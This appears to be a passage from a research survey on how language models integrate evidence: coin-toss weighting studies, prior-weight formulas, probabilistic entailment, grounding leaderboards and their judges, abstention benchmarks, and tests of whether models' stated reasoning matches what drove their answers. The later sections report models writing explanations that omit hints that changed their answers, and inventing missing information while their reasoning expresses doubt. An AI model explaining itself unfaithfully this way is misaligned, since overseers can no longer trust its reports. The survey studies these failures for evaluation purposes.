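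Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how firmly models hold an estimate by the number of new observations it is worth. They gave a model information about a coin, added new tosses, usually 16, and varied the proportion of heads in the old information and in the new. Suppose that adding 10 percentage points to the old proportion raises the final estimate by 6 points, while adding 10 to the new proportion raises it by 3. The old information counts twice as much as the 16 tosses, so it is worth:

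16 × 6/3 = 32 tosses

For an ideal reasoner, 64 old tosses carry the weight of 64 tosses, whether they are listed one by one or summarised as, for example, "48 heads and 16 tails". In nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, they carried the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when listed and 9 to 151 when summarised. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

These differences affect how much later evidence changes an estimate. After 48 heads in 64 tosses, the warranted estimate is 74%, and 4 heads in the next 16 tosses lower it to 65%. A model that treated the first 64 tosses as if they were 9 would end at about 44%, and one that treated them as 151 would end at about 70%.

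In a more direct comparison, Li and colleagues selected cases where a model gave nearly the same estimate whether it saw 64 tosses written out or summarized, and then added the same 16 tosses to each version. In four of the six models they ran on their own machines, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the written-out record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record, and in Qwen3-32B it moved about equally after both. Software that replaces a long conversation with a summary could therefore make a model respond less or more to new evidence, even if its current answer stays the same.

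Reasoning removed most of the problem, as it did in ProteinWorld. Three models that reasoned before answering wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether the tosses were summarized or written out. Among proprietary models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also gave both forms the weight of about 64 tosses, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a written-out record.

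The same study varied the reliability of a source. Each model was told the source's estimate of the chance of heads, and that the source's past reports had been accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. A sensible reasoner would rely less on the less reliable source from the start, and would stop relying on either source if the tosses clearly contradicted its estimate. Only Qwen3-32B did both. When asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, Llama 3.1 8B kept to the source's estimate after 16 new tosses. The other models revised the estimate, giving it the same weight as anywhere from 11 to 288 tosses. When asked about the next toss instead, Llama also revised the estimate.

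### A proposed law of evidence integration

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose a general formula for how a model responds when a tool, a document or a person suggests an answer:

final log-odds = prior weight × initial log-odds + effect of the evidence

A Bayesian reasoner has a prior weight of 1, and one who ignores the base rate completely has a prior weight of 0. In arithmetic tests with nine models, the prior weights were between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave too little weight to what they had thought before the suggestion. A doctor with a prior weight of 0.4 would shrink the prior of −20 decibans to −8, add 10 for the positive test, and get +2, or about 61% instead of the Bayesian answer of 9.2%.

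How much evidence should change an agent's expectations depends on the source's reliability and on the mistakes it tends to make. In one of their examples, a calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the answer is 127. Suppose the calculator is right half the time, and when the answer is 127, a tenth of its wrong reports are 137. The report then favours 137 over 127 by 0.5 to 0.05, or 10:1. If the calculator were right 90% of the time and a tenth of its wrong reports were still 137, the ratio would be 0.9 to 0.01, or 90:1. An evaluator who changes a source's reliability therefore also needs to specify its errors to calculate how much the agent's expectations should change.

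If a model applied a prior weight below 1 every time new evidence arrived, earlier evidence would count for less and the order would matter a lot. Suppose the doctor with a weight of 0.4 sees one positive and one negative result from independent tests. His final estimate would be about 12% if the negative result came last and about 66% if the positive one did. The warranted answer is 1.1% in either order. Kawada and Kellis report order effects of the kind their formula predicts. The effects in the biology benchmark were much smaller, but the models in that benchmark read all the evidence in a single prompt.

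A low prior weight may not always be a mistake. The initial log-odds in the formula come from the probability that the model will produce each answer, and this can differ from the probability that the answer is right. Suppose a model's initial odds are 999:1 for 127 over 137, but in such cases the more probable answer is right only nine times as often as the other. A prior weight of 0.32 would turn those odds into about 9:1, matching the model's record. To tell how much of the low weight is unwarranted, one would need to know how often the models' initial answers were right at each level of probability.

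Adopting a suggested answer is harder to defend when a model can check the answer itself. In problems with logical constraints, models correctly rejected a suggested answer when asked to check it, then adopted the same answer 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. Their verdict was a stated expectation, but it had little influence on what they did.

### When a change alters more than the evidence

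Adding evidence also makes a prompt longer, and a model may react to the length. To control for this, Li and colleagues altered two small models' internal activity so that they would predict a different proportion of heads, then added either 16 new tosses or a passage of similar length about a town library. The models lost most of the altered prediction after the tosses but kept it after the passage, so the tosses, and not merely the extra text, had changed their predictions. An evaluator can also keep the length constant, as Shao and colleagues did in one test by replacing one of the six reports with a copy, a paraphrase or a new report. Opus 5.5 and Sol moved by the right amount for a new report, and treated copies and paraphrases almost identically.

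Layout can matter even when the evidence is the same. Some of the models that Li and colleagues studied almost ignored 16 new tosses written on the same line as the old ones, but responded when the new tosses were on a separate line. The answer format can matter too. In a later run, under instructions not to show its reasoning, Haiku matched the exact posterior in 75 of 998 answers, down from 375 for the same problems. It is therefore best to test each change in several layouts and keep the answer instructions the same.

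Added text can also imply something the evaluator didn't intend. A model might take the letter that repeats a test result as a sign that another doctor examined the patient and thought the result important, or take details about her hobbies as a sign that one of them exposed her to the disease. A model that raises its estimate slightly for such reasons hasn't clearly made a mistake. The evaluator can reduce the problem by saying in every version of the prompt that the clinic automatically files copies of reports and that the file includes routine personal details.

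People can also reasonably disagree about how much a change should matter. When Igoe and colleagues paired a supporting result with its artificial opposite, they kept the other details of the experiment the same. A model that saw both might reasonably suspect that one was an error. The two results then wouldn't be independent in Turing's sense, so their joint weight needn't equal the sum of their separate weights. A gap in that test therefore isn't necessarily a mistake in inference.

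Leaving out the likelihoods creates a similar problem. Opus 5.5 matched the posterior calculated from the full figures in all 998 answers when the prompt included those figures, but in only 319 when Shao and colleagues described the dependence between reports in words instead. The model no longer had the information used in the calculation, though, so a different answer may still have been warranted. An evaluator who can't state the likelihoods can still use changes whose effect doesn't depend on them. A result that the model can recognise as a copy should add nothing, however strong the original was, and the order of the results shouldn't matter unless it gives information about how they were produced.

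## Judging support in ordinary text, and whether the model relied on it

Most text given to language models doesn't come with likelihoods. A model that reads a company's report and predicts next year's sales has evidence, but an evaluator can't calculate a reference posterior from it. She needs another way to judge how well the report supports the prediction. Even if the support is good, the model may have reached its prediction for a different reason, just as Turri's juror heard all the evidence but convicted the defendant for looking suspicious.

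### Three predictions from one notice

Suppose a model reads this notice about the faulty tests:

> The manufacturer recalled its March batch of tests on Monday. It has delivered replacements to 180 of the 200 clinics that bought them, and says the other 20 are likely to have theirs by Friday. It met eight of its last ten delivery dates.

One way to judge support is to ask whether the notice *entails* a claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the notice is. Researchers call this task natural language inference. A person or a model reads a premise and a claim and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The notice entails that most of the clinics have received replacements, but it doesn't strictly entail any of these predictions.

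| Prediction | Label | Reasonable probability |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the 200 clinics will have replacement tests on Friday | Neutral | Above 95% |
| The other 20 clinics will have theirs by Friday | Neutral | 70% to 80% |
| The manufacturer will recall another batch this year | Neutral | Low, but higher than before reading the notice |

The prediction about most of the clinics is nearly certain because 180 of them already have the tests, though the manufacturer could recall the replacements too. For the other 20 clinics, the manufacturer's record suggests 80%, or 75% for someone who started by treating every success rate as equally likely. The manufacturer's use of "likely" in its forecast suggests a similar figure. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) cites a 1967 study in which people put "likely" at 72% on average. But the record and the forecast aren't independent, since the manufacturer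 presumably considered its record when making the forecast.

An evaluator who required entailment would reject all three predictions and most others that people draw from reports, because text written before an event can rarely guarantee that the event will happen.

Another approach is to check *attribution*, which means asking whether a source supports a claim based on it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework in which a rater is given a question, an answer and a source, and decides whether that is the answer to the question given the information in the source. If a model writes that the manufacturer considers delivery by Friday likely, the notice fully supports the claim. If the model writes that the tests will arrive by Friday, it has dropped both the "likely" and the attribution to the manufacturer, and a careful rater should object.

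But attribution doesn't show whether the source deserves to be believed. If the manufacturer had met only two of its last ten dates, the sentence about what it considers likely would be just as attributable, though the record alone would warrant only about 25% confidence that it would meet the next one.

### Asking people for probabilities

*Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) replaced the three labels with probabilities. Online workers saw five pairs of sentences at a time and moved a slider for each pair to show how likely the claim was given the premise. The slider allowed finer distinctions near 0% and 100%. Two or three people rated each pair, and the researchers averaged their answers.

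One premise was "A man is singing into a microphone." An earlier dataset labelled all five of these claims neutral.

| Claim | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| A man performs a song | 95% |
| A man is performing on stage | 84% |
| A male performer is singing a special and meaningful song | 15% |
| A man is performing in a bar | 14% |
| A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium | 0.6% |

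Some of the other labels were misleading too. In one example, the premise was that a wrestler in red cries and one in blue celebrates. The dataset labeled "The wrestler in blue is undefeated" a contradiction, but people gave it a 50% chance of being true given the premise.

The estimates are noisy. When Chen and colleagues collected fresh ratings from three people per pair, the new averages correlated at 0.70 with the old ones, and the root-mean-square difference between them was about 28 percentage points. Ratings like these can separate the stadium from the stage, but they can't show whether a model should have said 70% or 90% about a particular claim.

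Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, trained language models to make such estimates. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, had the model assign a probability to each, and took the weighted average as its estimate. They trained on the 2019 human ratings and on estimates from four other language models on further texts. When those four models disagreed strongly, another model rated the reasoning behind each estimate, and estimates with better reasoning got more weight. They also used pairs of cases in which one claim was known to be more plausible than the other.

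Their best models' estimates had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the human ratings. Two language models without this training reached 0.63 and 0.70, and the new human raters from 2019 reached 0.73. The trained models therefore predicted the average rating better than a few new people did, but their estimates may not be better warranted, since the ratings themselves may be wrong. A rank correlation also ignores the level of the estimates, so a model that halved every probability would get the same score.

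Wang and colleagues also used cases in which an added sentence makes a claim more or less plausible. One trained model ranked these cases correctly 88% or 89% of the time, depending on the dataset. An evaluator can use this kind of test without exact probabilities, as long as people agree on the direction of the change.

### Probable claims that the text doesn't support

The probability of a claim given a text differs from the support the text provides for it. "The manufacturer will still be in business on Friday" was almost certain before the notice and remains so after it, though a recall counts slightly against it. By contrast, the notice might raise someone's probability of another recall this year from 2% to 8%. Another recall is still unlikely, but the notice provides about 6 decibans of evidence for it.

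A rater asked only how well the notice "supports" a claim could therefore answer either question. It is clearer to ask for the claim's probability twice, once without the notice and once with it.

Using the 2019 ratings, Chen and colleagues trained a model that saw only the claims, not the premises. Its predictions still had a correlation of about 0.41 with people's estimates. The researchers attribute this to hidden bias in how the original claims were written. Some of the correlation may also reflect real differences in how common the described events are, because a man singing at a crowded stadium is rarer than a man singing, whatever the premise.

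### Recognising that the evidence is insufficient

When a text doesn't contain enough information to answer a question, the model should say so. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definitive answer. The answer doesn't have to be true, because the source may be wrong. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

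This differs from entailment because the rater doesn't need to be given an answer. The researchers labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and texts themselves and tested several automatic raters against those labels. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one example, matched 93% of the labels. A specialised entailment model, which had to be given the correct answer, matched 83%.

They then tested models on text supplied by a search system. Retrieval made the models more accurate overall but less likely to decline a question. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Models also answered correctly in 35% to 62% of the cases where the context was insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and others the model had learned in training, so a correct answer doesn't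 show that the text supported it.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some are ordinary mathematics or science problems with everything before the final question deleted. In one of the paper's examples, a user writes that a vet prescribed her dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't state the dog's weight.

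Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Training models to reason made them worse, with two reasoning models abstaining about 24% less on average than the models they came from. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave definite answers even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states register that a problem has no solution, but their answers don't state this, which looks like a gap between a held expectation and a stated one. An instruction describing when to abstain helped. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

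Abstention is the wrong standard for most predictions. A notice published on Monday can't give a definitive answer about Friday's deliveries, but if it supports a 75% prediction, a model that answers "I don't know" ignores good evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues also count expressing uncertainty as abstaining, so a model that says 75% and one that says 20% could both pass, although the notice supports only 75%.

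A test called FaithEval has a similar problem. In an example from *Thomson* (2026), a text gives the number of people driving alone in 2009 but the number carpooling only for 2015, and the question is which group was larger in 2009. The approved answer is "unknown". But if ten times as many people drove alone in 2009 as carpooled in 2015, a reader should be fairly confident that more people drove alone in 2009, since commuting habits seldom change that much in six years. The approved answer is right only if the question is about what the text establishes.

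### Grounding benchmarks

A response is *grounded* in a document if the document supports every claim in the response. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,719 requests about documents, including summaries, questions and rewriting. The model must use only the document, which can be up to 32,000 tokens long. Judge models fail a response if any claim in it needs grounding but lacks it. They also disqualify responses too vague to help the user, such as a summary of a financial report that mentions only "challenges".

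Requiring every claim to be grounded is a strict standard for long responses. If each claim independently had a 98% chance of being grounded, only about 67% of 20-claim responses would pass.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the requests but changed the judges. In its December 2025 scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 with 70% each, Gemini 3 Pro with 69% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 62%. Newer models didn't always score higher than older ones, and GPT-5.1 scored 20 points lower than GPT-5. We can't compare these scores with the 83.6% that Google DeepMind (2024) reported for the leading model at the benchmark's launch, because that figure came from the earlier judges.

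It is also unclear how much of each score reflects the judges' mistakes. People rated 320 responses and found 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded. The counts below follow from the agreement figures that Cheng and colleagues report.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded responses accepted | 210 of 252 | 183 of 252 |
| Ungrounded responses caught | 33 of 68 | 46 of 68 |
| Overall agreement with people | 76% | 72% |

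A judge that called every response grounded would have agreed with people 79% of the time, more often than either of these judges, but it would have been useless because it would miss every ungrounded response. The researchers sensibly chose judges by a measure that weights grounded and ungrounded responses equally, but the error rates remain high.

Suppose the two judges made mistakes at these rates on every model's responses. A model whose responses were all grounded would score about 78%, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74% would be close to the highest possible score. A model with no grounded responses would score about 42%, yet two older OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, scored 36% and 29%. Either the judges' error rates vary between models, or many of those responses were marked as failing because they were unhelpful. Small differences on the leaderboard are therefore hard to interpret.

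The judge's instructions also matter. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts for their judges. GPT-4o accepted 98% of the ungrounded responses with one prompt and 32% with another. Its overall agreement with people was slightly higher with the first prompt (84% compared with 81%) because most of the responses were grounded. Kirichenko and colleagues report that their judge identified abstentions with 88% accuracy, which is also hard to assess without knowing how often models abstained. An evaluator should report how many unsupported claims a judge catches as well as how often it agrees with people.

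Judges can also reject good inferences. In tests reported in *MuninAI* (2026), a judge checked each claim against the passages a research assistant had retrieved. The claims it marked as unsupported typically combined several passages rather than being made up. The prediction about the 20 clinics likewise combines the manufacturer's forecast with its delivery record, and no single sentence in the notice establishes it.

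*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) gave eleven models geographic information about a city along with a false premise from the user, and labelled every claim in their answers by its source and correctness. Neither larger size nor a reasoning mode guaranteed that a model would stick to the information. A large model that accepted the false premise did worse than a smaller one that didn't.

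### Raters who know what happened

Suppose a rater has to judge whether the notice supported a 75% chance of delivery by Friday, and already knows that the 20 clinics got their tests a week late. The two dates the manufacturer missed now look like a clear warning. If the tests had arrived on time, the eight dates it met might have seemed decisive. This is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was.

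Telling raters to ignore the outcome may not be enough, since outcomes swayed the students in Baron and Hershey's studies even though most of those asked thought outcomes shouldn't count. It is safer to collect ratings before the event, or to choose raters who don't know how it turned out.

A judge model may have learned the outcome in training, so evaluators should give it invented passages or passages about events from after its release. They can also test directly for bias from knowing the outcome, by telling some raters that the tests arrived on time and others that they arrived late. Both groups see the same notice, so if their average ratings differ, the outcome has affected them. The same check works for judge models, and neither story has to be true.

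### Unmentioned hints

A model may not have used the evidence it cites, even when raters are sure that the evidence is good. The usual test adds a hint to the prompt, then checks whether the hint changes the model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues ran an early version in 2023. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises their finding as showing that models can write reasoning that rationalises an answer they took from a superficial cue in the prompt. The cue might be that option A is the right answer in every worked example.

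Suppose each of 100 questions has one designated wrong answer, and a model chooses it on 30 of them. When a hint points to that answer, the model chooses it on 70, and its explanation mentions the hint in 20 of those 70 cases. If the hint never turned the model away from the designated answer, it changed 40 answers. At most 20 of those 40 explanations mention the hint, so at least 20 omit something that changed the answer. In the other 30 cases, the model would have chosen the same answer without the hint, so an explanation that doesn't mention it may be accurate.

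Using a hint is sometimes reasonable. If the hint is that a specialist favours an answer, adopting that answer may be warranted, and only the explanation is at fault. But the position of the right answer in earlier examples has no bearing on whether this answer is true, so a model that relies on it has unwarranted confidence as well as a faulty explanation.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic studied models that reason at length before they answer. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, replied that written reasoning may be highly informative even when it is "unfaithful" in this sense. A good argument for their view is that a model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but may need to write out a long calculation. In ProteinWorld, Gemma got 96.7% for Xylocorein only when it could write out its reasoning, so that reasoning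 evidently contributed to the answer.

Later results depend on the type of test. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models that didn't reason, but the comparison used only hints that invited the model to agree with the user. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that faithfulness also varies with how a cue reaches the model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) concerns open-weight models whose final answers differ in faithfulness from the reasoning before them. A model might mention a hint in its reasoning but leave it out of the answer the user reads.

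Artificial hints are unusual, so ordinary questions are worth checking too. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) checks them by looking for contradictions. If a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, its two explanations can't both be sound. Reasoning models did better than other models on these tests but weren't entirely faithful.

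### Removing the cited evidence

An evaluator can also delete the evidence that a model cites. Suppose two models both give a 75% chance that the remaining tests will arrive by Friday, and both cite the manufacturer's delivery record. For one model, either the record or the manufacturer's forecast would be enough to give that estimate, while the other does not use the record.

| Version of the notice | Model that accepts either | Model that ignores the record |
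|---|---|---|
| Complete | 75% | 75% |
| Without the delivery record | 75% | 75% |
| Without the manufacturer's forecast | 75% | 50% |
| Without either | 50% | 50% |

If the evaluator deletes only the record, neither model changes its answer, and she might conclude that both gave a false explanation. To tell them apart, she has to delete the forecast and keep the record.

Changing the record is often more informative than deleting it. Someone who started by treating every success rate as equally likely, and who has only the record to go on, should put the chance of success at 75% after eight successes in ten attempts, 50% after five and 25% after two. A model whose answers follow these figures is almost certainly using the record, while one that answers 75% each time isn't, even if its explanation cites the record.

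An evaluator can also edit the written reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted, the model may have ignored the text, or it may have reasoned well by noticing the mistake and correcting it. The evaluator can look for a correction in what the model writes next, but the model may have noticed the mistake without writing one.

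### What these tests can establish about basing

On most accounts, a belief is based on a reason only if the reason helps to cause it. So if no change to the delivery record ever affects a model's answer, even with the forecast removed, the answer isn't based on the record. This is the firmest conclusion an evaluator can draw from the tests, and it still assumes that they have tried enough variations.

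A change in the answer is weaker evidence, since something can cause a belief without being a reason for it, as with Plantinga's spilled tea. A model might raise its estimate whenever a text contains a large number. It would then be right to raise it on reading that the manufacturer met "eight of its last ten" dates, but it would raise it just as much on reading that the manufacturer had *missed* eight. Testing the model on both versions would reveal this.

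*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* repeats Parcalabescu and Frank's more general objection that tests of faithfulness measure whether a model's outputs are consistent rather than how it works inside. Altering internal activity, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did with the flight recommendations, comes closer to answering this objection. But for many purposes, an evaluator mainly wants to know whether the model will respond correctly when the next manufacturer has a worse record, and changing the record tests that directly.

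The results also describe a model's general tendencies more reliably than they describe any single answer. If changing the record usually changes the estimate, the model usually relies on the record. But in one conversation, it may have reached 75% from the word "likely" and cited the record afterwards.
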